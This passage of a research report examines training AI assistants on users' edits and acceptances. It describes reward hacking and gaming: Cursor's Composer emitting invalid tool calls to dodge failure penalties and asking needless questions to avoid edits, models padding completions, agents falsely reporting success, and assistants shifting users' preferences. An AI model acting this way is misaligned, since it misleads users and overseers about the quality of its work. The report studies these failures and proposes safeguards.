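in which the person judges each step by the preferences they have at the time. An agent that minimizes total edits has essentially this goal, because each edit comes from the user as they are that day.

Suppose an assistant drafts emails for a manager. If it imitates the manager's style, it does so imperfectly, and the manager makes five edits per email. If it uses its default style, the manager makes 20 edits to each of the first ten emails, then gets used to the style and makes only one edit per email. From the 48th email on, the default style has required fewer edits in total. An agent that minimizes total edits and plans at least that far ahead would therefore choose to change the manager's taste.

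Carroll and colleagues study a simple case in which a person's preferences can change from one set to another but not back. They prove that if the agent's average reward after the change is higher than any it could get without the change, every optimal strategy changes the person's preferences, provided the agent plans far enough ahead.

The manager is worse off by their old taste, but the emails are fine by their new one. More information wouldn't necessarily settle which taste should count, since the manager could be well informed both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such an agent and find problems with all of them. For example, if the agent always follows the person's initial preferences, it may hold them to views they would have outgrown. If it can act only when every version of the person would prefer the result to no action, it may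 never be able to act. The researchers still think acceptable compromises are possible, because people manage to help each other without having solved this problem.

CIPHER and the training methods tested by Misra and colleagues work on one draft at a time, so they don't plan 48 emails ahead. But a company could select for the same effect by testing several assistants for six months and keeping the one with the fewest edits.

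### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition of a proxy that can be gamed. Applied to edits, it says that edit cost C is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

C(π) < C(π′) and V(π) < V(π′)

where V is the value to the user. In other words, switching from π′ to π reduces edits but leaves the user worse off. Always writing Draft B instead of Draft A is an example.

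An agent can reduce edits while serving the user less well, even if edit counts rank every individual draft correctly. Suppose an excellent draft needs no edits and is worth 100 to the user, a fair one needs two edits and is worth 90, and a terrible one needs ten and is worth nothing. An agent that always writes fair drafts averages two edits and a value of 90. One that writes excellent drafts 85% of the time and terrible ones 15% of the time averages 1.5 edits and a value of 85. Minimizing edits favors the second agent because ten edits is much too small a penalty for a worthless draft.

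Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. If an agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures, then a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, apart from trivial cases where one of the two gives all policies the same score. For edits, this means value must fall by the same amount with each additional edit. Limiting the agent to policies that score well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

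The result is less discouraging for a company choosing among a few finished assistants. For any finite set of distinct policies, some proxy that isn't a perfect copy of the goal can't be hacked, though edit effort may not be that proxy. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, because training may never reach the harmful policy. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for edit effort but doesn't establish how likely hacking is.

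### Would bad results drive users away?

Defenders of the measure might reply that a bad draft eventually has consequences for the assistant. If customers complain about the wrong date in Draft B, the manager will check the next draft more carefully or stop using the assistant. This defense works if the harm appears soon, the user can trace it to the draft, and the training signal includes what happens afterward. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which increases clicks today but makes people trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next click will always choose clickbait, but one that optimizes over a longer period may not. Williams and colleagues similarly note that users would probably discover a false booking eventually.

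But the later reaction may have to be large to outweigh the edits saved. Draft B saves 11.6 edits compared with A, and the manager misses its error 60% of the time. If the manager traces one in ten missed errors back to the assistant, each discovery would have to lead to about 193 more edits before A had the lower count. Losing the customer could be a stronger deterrent, but only if the developer counts it.

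Some faults don't produce complaints. Röttger and colleagues had readers play a game in which they could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's writer. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 2.5 pence more than unassisted ones when the AI had greatly distorted how the writer came across, but only 0.6 pence more when it had distorted this little. A writer may therefore get a better response from text that misrepresents them than from accurate text. If an assistant has changed what the user wants, the user also sees nothing to complain about.

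### Would competition punish it?

A rival could plausibly win customers with a more accurate assistant where buyers can switch easily and measure results directly, as a hospital might by auditing the replies its clinicians send. If buyers judge assistants by how little they have to edit, competition will increase the pressure to reduce edits by any means.

Users may also prefer AI drafts that distort their views. Röttger and colleagues tested drafts that exaggerated writers' political views 55% less, but writers then preferred the AI's version to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because the drafts also made them sound less clear and confident. The researchers conclude that developers have little incentive to fix the distortion unless someone finds a way around this trade-off.

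### Would staying close to the original model prevent it?

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. The idea is that edits track quality reasonably well for ordinary drafts, so a model that keeps writing ordinary drafts shouldn't go far wrong. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a theorem. If the proxy and the true goal have a correlation of r under the starting model, then

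true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new model's behavior has moved from the starting model's. It grows especially fast when the new model often does things the starting model rarely did.

The guarantee is useful only if the correlation is fairly strong. Suppose the χ² distance is 0.25 and training has improved the edit score by 0.45 standard deviations, close to the maximum of 0.5 for that distance. With a correlation of .64, the average Graham and colleagues found in translation, the true gain is at least 0.10 standard deviations. With a correlation of .32, the strength of the link Gröner and Chiou found between people's ratings and their edits, the lower bound is −0.07, so users could end up slightly worse off.

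Limits help in experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small model's quality scores and used a larger model's scores as the true goal. The larger model's score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a limit, but rose slightly, to 16.8 with the usual kind of limit and 16.9 with one based on χ².

Limits on how far the agent can move from its starting model can't help much if that model already makes the mistake. Suppose it writes Draft A and Draft B equally often. Under the formula Misra and colleagues use for the optimal policy, a strict limit (β = 50) raises the share of Draft B to 56%, and a looser one (β = 10) raises it to 76%. The stricter limit reduces the shift toward the worse draft but doesn't reverse it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because Draft B needs fewer edits even though it is worse.

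Limits on individual actions are also weaker over a long series of interactions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. One policy stayed close to the original at each step and gave only slightly less insulin, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, each email an assistant writes could look much like the original model's, yet several hundred of them could change what the manager considers a good email.

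## What has happened when systems were tuned or trained on edits and acceptances?

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on its customers' reactions, and the agent has twice learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes both cases. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests whether it has become worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers can get several new versions in a day.

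The first problem came from missing data. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in a fixed format, and Cursor originally discarded every example in which the call was invalid. When Composer attempted a hard task and failed, training made that kind of attempt less likely, but it never did the same to invalid calls. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding. Trying then scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

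The second problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, since code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made asking more questions a disadvantage, and the share of responses containing an edit would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the fall because it was monitoring that share, and it stabilized the share by changing the reward.

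Training on user responses still seems to have helped overall. When Cursor tested an improved version of Composer 1.5 against the old one, the agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are small and a little hard to interpret. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which could have reduced dissatisfaction by itself. Persistence counts only the edits an agent makes, so an agent that asked a question before every risky edit would also score better.

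### Do real users make gaming harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects responses and turns them into rewards. They also argue that it is harder to sustain, because real users are trying to get something done. Cheating that would only raise the model's score in a simulation leads these users to complain, and Cursor can treat their complaints as bug reports.

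Training on real work avoids two problems with simulations. The first is that simulations have loopholes too. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models sometimes recognize a fake environment and try tricks to get more reward there. The second is that simulated users edit differently from real ones, as Gröner and Chiou found. A five-hour cycle also allows quick fixes when training on real work goes wrong.

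But Jackson and colleagues don't credit users with catching the hack in either of Cursor's own examples. Users presumably saw their tasks fail after the broken tool calls, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so the failures never counted against the model. Cursor's monitoring caught the excess of clarifying questions. Some users probably found the questions annoying, yet the reward still favored asking them. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", but whether it does is in doubt.

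The argument also covers only faults that users notice soon. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An hour is long enough to find out that a page doesn't load, but a security hole can go unnoticed for months. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, users objected no more often when the agent wrote all the code, although that code introduced more vulnerabilities. Cursor would therefore get no bug report if training made such code more common.

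Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help with faults visible in the result, but users will also have much more code to check at once.

### When is a suggestion worth showing?

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts the programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, wanted it to learn when to suggest nothing. They illustrate the method with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, showing a suggestion earns on average

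0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing it pays only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. (The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.)

This is safer than rewarding the acceptance rate itself. Suppose Tab could make a suggestion at 100 different moments, and the chance of acceptance is 90% at 10 of them, 40% at another 40, and 10% at the remaining 50.

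| Policy | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 100 | 30 | 30% | 5 |
| Show if the chance is above 25% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 12.5 |
| Show only the near-certain ones | 10 | 9 | 90% | 6.5 |

A model trained to maximize the acceptance rate would show only the ten near-certain suggestions, so users would lose most of the suggestions they would have accepted. Cursor's reward favors the middle policy.

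The 25% threshold is a judgment that a rejected suggestion does a third as much harm as an accepted one does good. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive a threshold from the programmer's time instead. A suggestion is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance is above

(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting)

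Suppose checking takes 3 seconds, there is no wait, and writing the code takes 20 seconds. If an accepted suggestion needs 5 seconds of editing, the threshold is 3/15, or 20%. If it needs 14 seconds, the threshold rises to 50%. The right threshold therefore depends on how long editing takes after acceptance, which the simple Tab reward leaves out. But these times are hard to predict. The researchers' best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so they settled for predicting acceptance alone.

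### Higher acceptance from fewer suggestions

After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This looks like a real improvement, because users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

GitHub reports similar figures for a Copilot feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. GitHub trained this model on another model's judgments, not on users' acceptances, but used acceptance rates and other measures to decide which versions to release. The last column below multiplies the first two changes, assuming the number of chances to make a suggestion stayed the same.

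| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Of the three Copilot releases, April had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but by far the largest rise in the number of accepted suggestions. November had the largest rise in acceptance rate, although users probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. November may still have been an improvement, since developers had complained of too many suggestions and then hid them less often, but the acceptance rate alone can't show whether it was.

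*AI Code Completion* (2025), from the programming software company JetBrains, describes a small filter that decides whether to show each code suggestion. The company trained the filter on users' logs, giving an accepted suggestion less weight the more the user went on to change it. The acceptance rate rose by about 50% and explicit cancellations fell by about 40%. Hiding suggestions could have reduced the share of code that came from completions, but that share held steady.

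Later tests were less reassuring. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that filters for three programming languages raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, while the share of code from completions fell by 10% to 14%. Each test had fewer than 300 users, and the falls could be due to chance. A larger test, with 3,511 users, used a model that decides whether to generate a suggestion at all. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%, a statistically significant loss. De Moor and colleagues think that filters mostly improve how users perceive the tool, and doubt that people will keep paying for one that only makes them feel faster.

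The acceptance rate can rise while the number of accepted suggestions falls. Mozannar and colleagues used the logs of 535 programmers to estimate what would have happened if a filter had hidden some of Copilot's suggestions. One version would have hidden 53 of every 100 suggestions, including about five that the programmers had accepted. The number accepted would have fallen from 22.5 to about 18, but the acceptance rate among the suggestions still shown would have risen from 22.5% to about 38%. (Mozannar and colleagues calculate 45.6%, which they expect is too high.) A company that tracked only the rate would see a large improvement, even though programmers had lost a fifth of the suggestions they wanted.

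A filter can also raise the acceptance rate by learning which users tend to accept suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects that had accepted more in the past. Suppose half of a company's users accept 40% of suggestions and the other half accept 10%. If the filter stops showing suggestions to the second half, the overall rate rises from 25% to 40% without any improvement in the suggestions.

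### Short suggestions and padded ones

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub gives no figures for how often that happened.

If a model writes five lines and each has a 90% chance of being right, all five are right only 59% of the time. Showing one line at a time should therefore raise acceptance, even though the programmer would rather have all five. To test this, Mozannar and colleagues trained a model on Copilot's logs to predict acceptance, then applied it to 164 short programming problems with known solutions. For each problem, it scored every opening portion of the correct solution, from the first token to the full solution.

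When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the highest-scoring portion was equally likely to be any length. When the prompt also contained at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring portion ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for over 60 of the 164 problems, compared with about 33 if all lengths were equally likely. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token. No candidate contained an error, so avoiding errors doesn't explain the preference for short ones.

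Mozannar and colleagues point out that the logs contained only Copilot's own suggestions, so if these were mostly short, the scoring model may have learned to favor short ones for that reason. They also note that they ranked existing text and didn't train a model to write suggestions, so we don't know how strong the effect would be in a product.

GitHub now also optimizes for the number of characters that users accept and keep, among other measures. Its new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But an early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

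GitHub describes the reward in terms of quality, relevance and helpfulness, so this may not be a case of gaming users' behavior. Still, counting retained characters could easily encourage the same padding. Suppose users accept a 40-character line half the time, for an average of 20 retained characters. If the model adds a 60-character comment and acceptance falls to 40%, the average doubles to 40, as long as users keep the comment.

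Cognition, which owns the code editor Windsurf, avoided the first problem by keeping the frequency of suggestions constant. The company explains in *Windsurf Tab v2* that anyone can raise the acceptance rate by predicting less often, and that a better goal is the total amount of code the tool helps people write. Its new model produced 54% more characters per prediction at the same acceptance rate.

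Cognition's training went wrong in another way. When a user had just typed "def", the start of a Python function, a model could propose a change that made the file runnable again instead of helping to finish the function. The company says this hack is easy to correct but that similar ones turn up in every situation. The cause was probably a reward for working code, which is a poor goal for a half-typed line even though it makes sense for a finished program.

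### Training on edits to text

Companies also train writing tools on edits. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a tool that summarizes conversations for customer support staff, who correct the summaries as they work. Because some edits reflect personal preference or the details of one case, the developers train only on edits that a language model and human reviewers judge to be clear improvements. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), support staff choose between two suggested replies and record whether they used one. An expert and a model then check these records for conflicts. Both teams evidently doubt that raw edits or choices are good enough to train on.

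When Misra and colleagues trained models to prefer edited texts to the original drafts, some tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before measuring edit distance, so their results don't include it. The repetition was a failure of training rather than a way of gaming the measure, because users would have had to delete it all.

An older machine translation study comes closer to testing edit distance as a target. In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tuned the same translation system to different automatic scores, including translation edit rate and the word-overlap score BLEU. Earlier research had found that edit rate agreed better with human judgments than BLEU did.

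In Chinese-to-English translation, the version tuned to edit rate did better on edit rate than the version tuned to BLEU (71.3 against 76.8, where lower is better) but worse on BLEU (28.8 against 31.8, where higher is better). When people compared the translations, they tended to prefer versions tuned to BLEU, or to a related score called NIST, over those tuned to edit distance. Edit rate was therefore the worse score to optimize, even though it agreed better with people's judgments.

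Cer and colleagues measured edits against independent translations rather than users' corrections, and their systems were far simpler than today's language models. They also compared one tuning target with another, so the result doesn't show that tuning to edit distance made translations worse than no tuning. But it is an example of a measure that works less well once systems are optimized for it.

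### Which routes have appeared in products?

| Way of improving the score | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Producing output that the training data leaves out | Product: Composer's broken tool calls |
| Asking a question instead of making an edit | Product: Composer |
| Making fewer suggestions | Products: Cursor Tab, Copilot and JetBrains, by design and often to users' benefit |
| Padding | Training of a product model at GitHub, apparently with a different kind of reward |
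| Offering short, partial suggestions | Experiment by Mozannar and colleagues; GitHub describes it as a risk |
| Falsely reporting success | Experiment by Williams and colleagues, with simulated users who gave ratings |
| Writing vaguely, hiding errors or making drafts hard to change | Argument only, as an effect of training on edits |
| Changing what the user wants | Argument only, as an effect of training on edits; experiments show that biased assistants can shift opinions |

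The two Composer cases are the clearest examples from a product, and in both, the model avoided work that might count against it. That may be because such avoidance is easier to detect, since a company can see a fall in the share of responses that contain edits. Hidden errors or a gradual change in users' taste would only make the company's figures look better. Companies also choose which failures to publish, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that these less visible failures haven't occurred.

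## How can the measure be made more trustworthy?

A developer can't find hidden errors or a gradual change in users' taste by watching edit figures more closely, so most remedies use information from outside the edit log.

### Weighting edits by importance

A developer can weight edits by severity, as translation companies do with errors. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark the errors in more than 100,000 translated segments. A minor error counted for 1 point, a major one for 5, a trivial punctuation error for 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyze for 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart, so the weight doesn't measure how much an error harms a reader.

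The weight given to major errors can decide which assistant ranks higher. Suppose one assistant's drafts need ten minor corrections and one major one per page, and another's need three minor and two major. If a minor correction counts as 1 point and a major one as 5, the second assistant is better (13 points against 15), but if a major one counts as 10, it is worse (23 against 20). A developer should at least check whether the ranking stays the same under other plausible weights.

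Some evidence suggests that severity matters to readers. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), the number of major errors in a translation correlated at −.52 with its quality score, and the number of minor errors at only −.20. Severity scoring also changed the rankings in the study by Freitag and colleagues. The official contest ratings had put one human translation last among ten English-to-German entries, while the severity scores put all three human translations ahead of every machine translation. But a separate group of professionals who gave simple ratings from 0 to 6 also put the three human translations first, so the judges' expertise may have mattered more than the severity weights.

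Rating severity needn't take long. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians rated each type of problem in a note from 0 to 5 for potential harm, and Taylor and colleagues deducted 0.2 points for each step on that scale. Entering the ratings took a median of 38 seconds. However, the ratings were each physician's own judgment, and weighting by severity can't account for errors that nobody noticed.

### Estimating the errors that users miss

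A developer can estimate how many errors users miss by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the users correct. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, trace the method to Mills, who developed it in 1972 to estimate how many errors remained in a computer program. The estimate is

errors present ≈ real errors fixed / share of planted errors caught

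Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors and fix 20 real ones in 1,000 drafts. The drafts then contained about 50 real errors, and reviewers missed about 30 of them. If the 40% comes from catching 20 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 28% and 54%, so the drafts could have contained between 37 and 72 real errors.

The method assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If the reviewers catch only 20% of the real errors, there were 100 rather than the estimated 50. Aurigemma and Panko tested people on spreadsheets with 97 errors that students had made naturally. People found 56% of them, about the same as in earlier studies with planted errors. Error-checking software did far worse on natural errors. The best tool in one earlier study had caught 84% of the planted errors, but Aurigemma and Panko's two tools usefully flagged natural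 errors in only 0.5% of opportunities. The studies used different tools, but most of the planted errors were also of kinds that such software looks for.

The average result for people is encouraging, but they caught some types of error more often than others. They found 69% of the slips in entering a formula or number but only 48% of the errors in planning what to enter. A developer who plants misspelled names and applies their catch rate to plausible wrong dates will probably underestimate how many dates are wrong. Aurigemma and Panko cite earlier research in which planting errors gave good estimates for easy errors but poor ones for hard errors.

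Airports already test their staff this way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of these fake threats. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they found visible flaws or something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of them. If screeners recognize some fakes as fakes, the 88% overstates how well they would catch a real weapon. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of those of bags, so realistic planting seems possible.

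Planting too many errors can also change the detection rate. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people missed more targets when targets appeared in 2% of images than in 50%. Users who often encounter planted errors may likewise read more carefully than usual. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of automated reviewers, spreads its planted errors over several copies of each paper so that no copy contains an unusual number. Before the text went out, a writing assistant would also have to remove any planted error the user missed.

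The detection rate needs measuring again whenever the assistant changes, because people may check less as they come to trust it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows this effect in an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When they gave a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. Whether people react as strongly is unknown, though Biro and colleagues suspected a similar effect in the physicians they studied.

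Another method needs no planted errors and estimates the total number of errors from the overlap in what independent reviewers find. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, a second finds 15, and 10 of these are errors they both found. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so the second reviewer's 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 30. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) notes that a usable estimate requires at least four reviewers. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, because the reviewers then find the same easy ones.

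Omissions are especially hard to catch in any kind of review. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, says that the only way to find a missing precedent is to redo the research.

### Having experts review a sample

A developer can also send a random sample of finished texts to experts. Lijo recommends having the experts review work done both with and without the assistant, since people make errors unaided too, and not telling them which is which. The comparison shows how much time the assistant saves and how much it raises the share of texts that contain an error. If an assistant saves 18 minutes per task but adds an error to 3 texts in 100, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with (18 / 0.03).

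Serious errors are rare, so the sample has to be large. If 1% of texts contain a serious error, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that the error rate is below q, a developer needs about 3/q reviews with no errors, or about 300 if q is 1%.

Few companies can afford that for every release, so many will have a language model check all the texts and experts check only some. The experts' sample then shows how often the model is wrong, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula for correcting the model's figures:

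true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of faulty texts that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of sound texts that it passes. Suppose the checker flags 10% of texts, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%. The true rate of faulty texts is then (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02), or 21%. If the specificity is 95%, the true rate falls to 14%. A small error in the specificity can change the result a lot.

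The correction fails when the checker is weak or the experts' sample is too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a checker caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in a customer-service system. Even if such a checker reports an error rate of zero, that result puts no limit on the true rate.

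Combining an automatic measure with a sample of human ratings can still save a lot of work. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, found that automatic metrics alone agreed with human evaluation in only about half of the comparisons between two systems. By statistically modeling each metric's errors, they reached the same result as a full human evaluation in 95% of cases, with about half as many human ratings. Edit distance could plausibly replace the automatic metric in this method, though the study didn't test it.

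### Comparing with text the user wrote unaided

PLUME's users write every text from scratch so that a draft can't influence them. In a product, a developer could instead withhold the draft for a small random share of requests, or ask the user for the main point before showing the draft. Comparing the content of the draft with what the user wrote makes more sense than comparing the wording, because two good texts can have few words in common. For instance, the developer could check whether both give the same deadline or take the same position.

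The comparison takes some of the effort that the assistant should save. A difference also isn't always a fault, because the draft may have reminded the manager of a better argument. If months of stiff drafts have already changed the manager's taste, their unaided emails will be stiff too, so the developer also needs writing from before the manager started using the assistant.

### Counting the work the agent avoids

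If an agent keeps its edit count low by producing less, the measure should divide by requests instead of drafts and include the work the agent left to the user. Suppose two assistants each receive 100 requests, and users write about 60 words themselves whenever they get no draft.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests drafted | 95 | 60 |
| Words edited per draft | 8 | 3 |
| Words edited or written per request | 10.6 | 25.8 |

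Assistant B looks better per draft but leaves users with more than twice as much work per request. Cursor's decision to count Composer's broken tool calls as failures follows the same logic.

The measure should also penalize questions, most naturally by the time the user takes to answer them. But weighing that time only against the edits saved still undervalues questions that prevent errors the user would have missed. A better score would therefore depend on how the finished task turns out, such as whether the password page works or the report arrives on time.

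### Checking what happens later

Some faults show up only after the user has sent the text or merged the code. To find them, a developer can look for reverted code, complaints and replies asking for missing information, or ask the user a week later whether the text served its purpose. But these signals arrive late and can have other causes. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) scores the tone of programmers' messages to an assistant and tests whether the scores correlate with users leaving. It points out that a user's departure doesn't show what dissatisfied them.

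Large online services have compared early and late results for years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that changes rarely look good at first and then turn out badly. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

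However, the exceptions often involve content quality. When Facebook removed some quality signals, including one that penalized clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. A change that makes drafts easier to accept but less accurate seems closer to this case than to a typical Netflix test.

### Testing whether fewer edits cause satisfaction

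These companies use the term "surrogate" for an early measure that predicts a later outcome. They validate surrogates with past A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of a product. To validate edit effort, a developer would calculate how much each tested change lowered edit effort and how much it raised satisfaction months later. Edit effort is a good surrogate if the changes that lowered it most also raised satisfaction most.

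A correlation across users doesn't establish this. Suppose an assistant has one relaxed user and one exacting user, and an update makes its drafts vaguer.

| | Edits before | Edits after | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed user | 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Exacting user | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 |

The update lowered edits and made both users less satisfied. Yet both before and after the update, the user who edits less is more satisfied, because relaxed people edit less and give higher ratings whatever they receive. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, in which estimates that didn't use the random assignment were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

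Past A/B tests can also mislead. If one group happens to contain more relaxed users, it will have fewer edits and higher satisfaction even when the change did nothing. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with simulated tests in which the true effects on the proxy and the outcome correlate at only .2, but the measured effects would correlate at about .53 because of added noise. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple fix. They randomly split the users in each test and measure the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other, so a chance surplus of relaxed users in one half can't affect both figures.

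A validated surrogate is reliable only for changes like the ones used to validate it. One participant in the workshop gave the example of a company that finds that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification on day seven, more people will be active that day, but their activity will no longer predict whether they are active on day 60. Similarly, past updates that reduced edits by making drafts more accurate provide no evidence about a model that reduces edits by being vague. Companies also tend to stop harmful tests early, so they have less evidence about harmful changes. Surrogate validation can therefore justify using edit effort to choose between ordinary updates, but it provides little support for training a model to reduce edit effort.

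### Keeping edit cost out of the training signal

The most direct protection against gaming is to train on something else, such as software tests or expert ratings, and use edit effort only for monitoring. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for discouraging edits, and an unexplained fall in edits is a reason to investigate. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and entirely unedited notes, because a change in either can mean that physicians are reviewing less carefully. If the company releases only versions with low edit counts, some pressure to discourage edits remains, but much less.

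The drawback is that the model no longer learns from what users know. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model revised with and without the user's feedback. The feedback led to more improvements in substance as opposed to style, yet a model acting as judge preferred the answers revised without it (57.3% against 28.9%, with the rest ties). A developer who replaces users with such a judge would lose some of what users know. But *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which analyzes follow-up messages in two large collections of real chats, describes the feedback in them as a noisy signal to learn from.

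As a compromise, developers can learn from what users changed but not from how much, as coactive learning does. Developers who train on edit effort can also limit how far the model moves from its starting point, though this only slows the shift toward faults the starting model already has.

### Using several signals

A second signal helps only if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose 100 drafts each contain an error and users fix 40 of them. A developer adds a checker that also catches 40. If it catches the same 40, 60 errors remain. If it catches errors independently of the users, 36 remain, and if it catches only errors that users miss, 20 remain.

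Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a large benefit from combining checkers that miss different errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems check them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, so a model trained against all of these checkers could still learn to leave things out. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also accumulate when a developer pools several checkers.

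Acceptance, retention and edit distance are a poor combination by this standard, because all three depend on the same user reading the same draft. If the manager overlooks a wrong date, the draft scores well on all three. The three training signals that Misra and colleagues take from each edit have the same weakness, since none contains information about an error the user left alone.

Signals about how closely the user read the draft could add new information. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) studies mouse and eye movements as feedback on a model's answers. In principle, such data could show whether the manager looked at the date before sending the email. But behavior in the study varied greatly between people and depended strongly on the length of the answer, so a developer would have to allow for both.

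If a developer adds the signals into one score, a large fall in edits can offset a rise in errors. It is safer to release a new version only if edits fall and the error rate in expert reviews doesn't rise. Even that rule requires many reviews, because with 300 reviewed texts per version, an increase in the error rate from 3% to 5% could easily go undetected.
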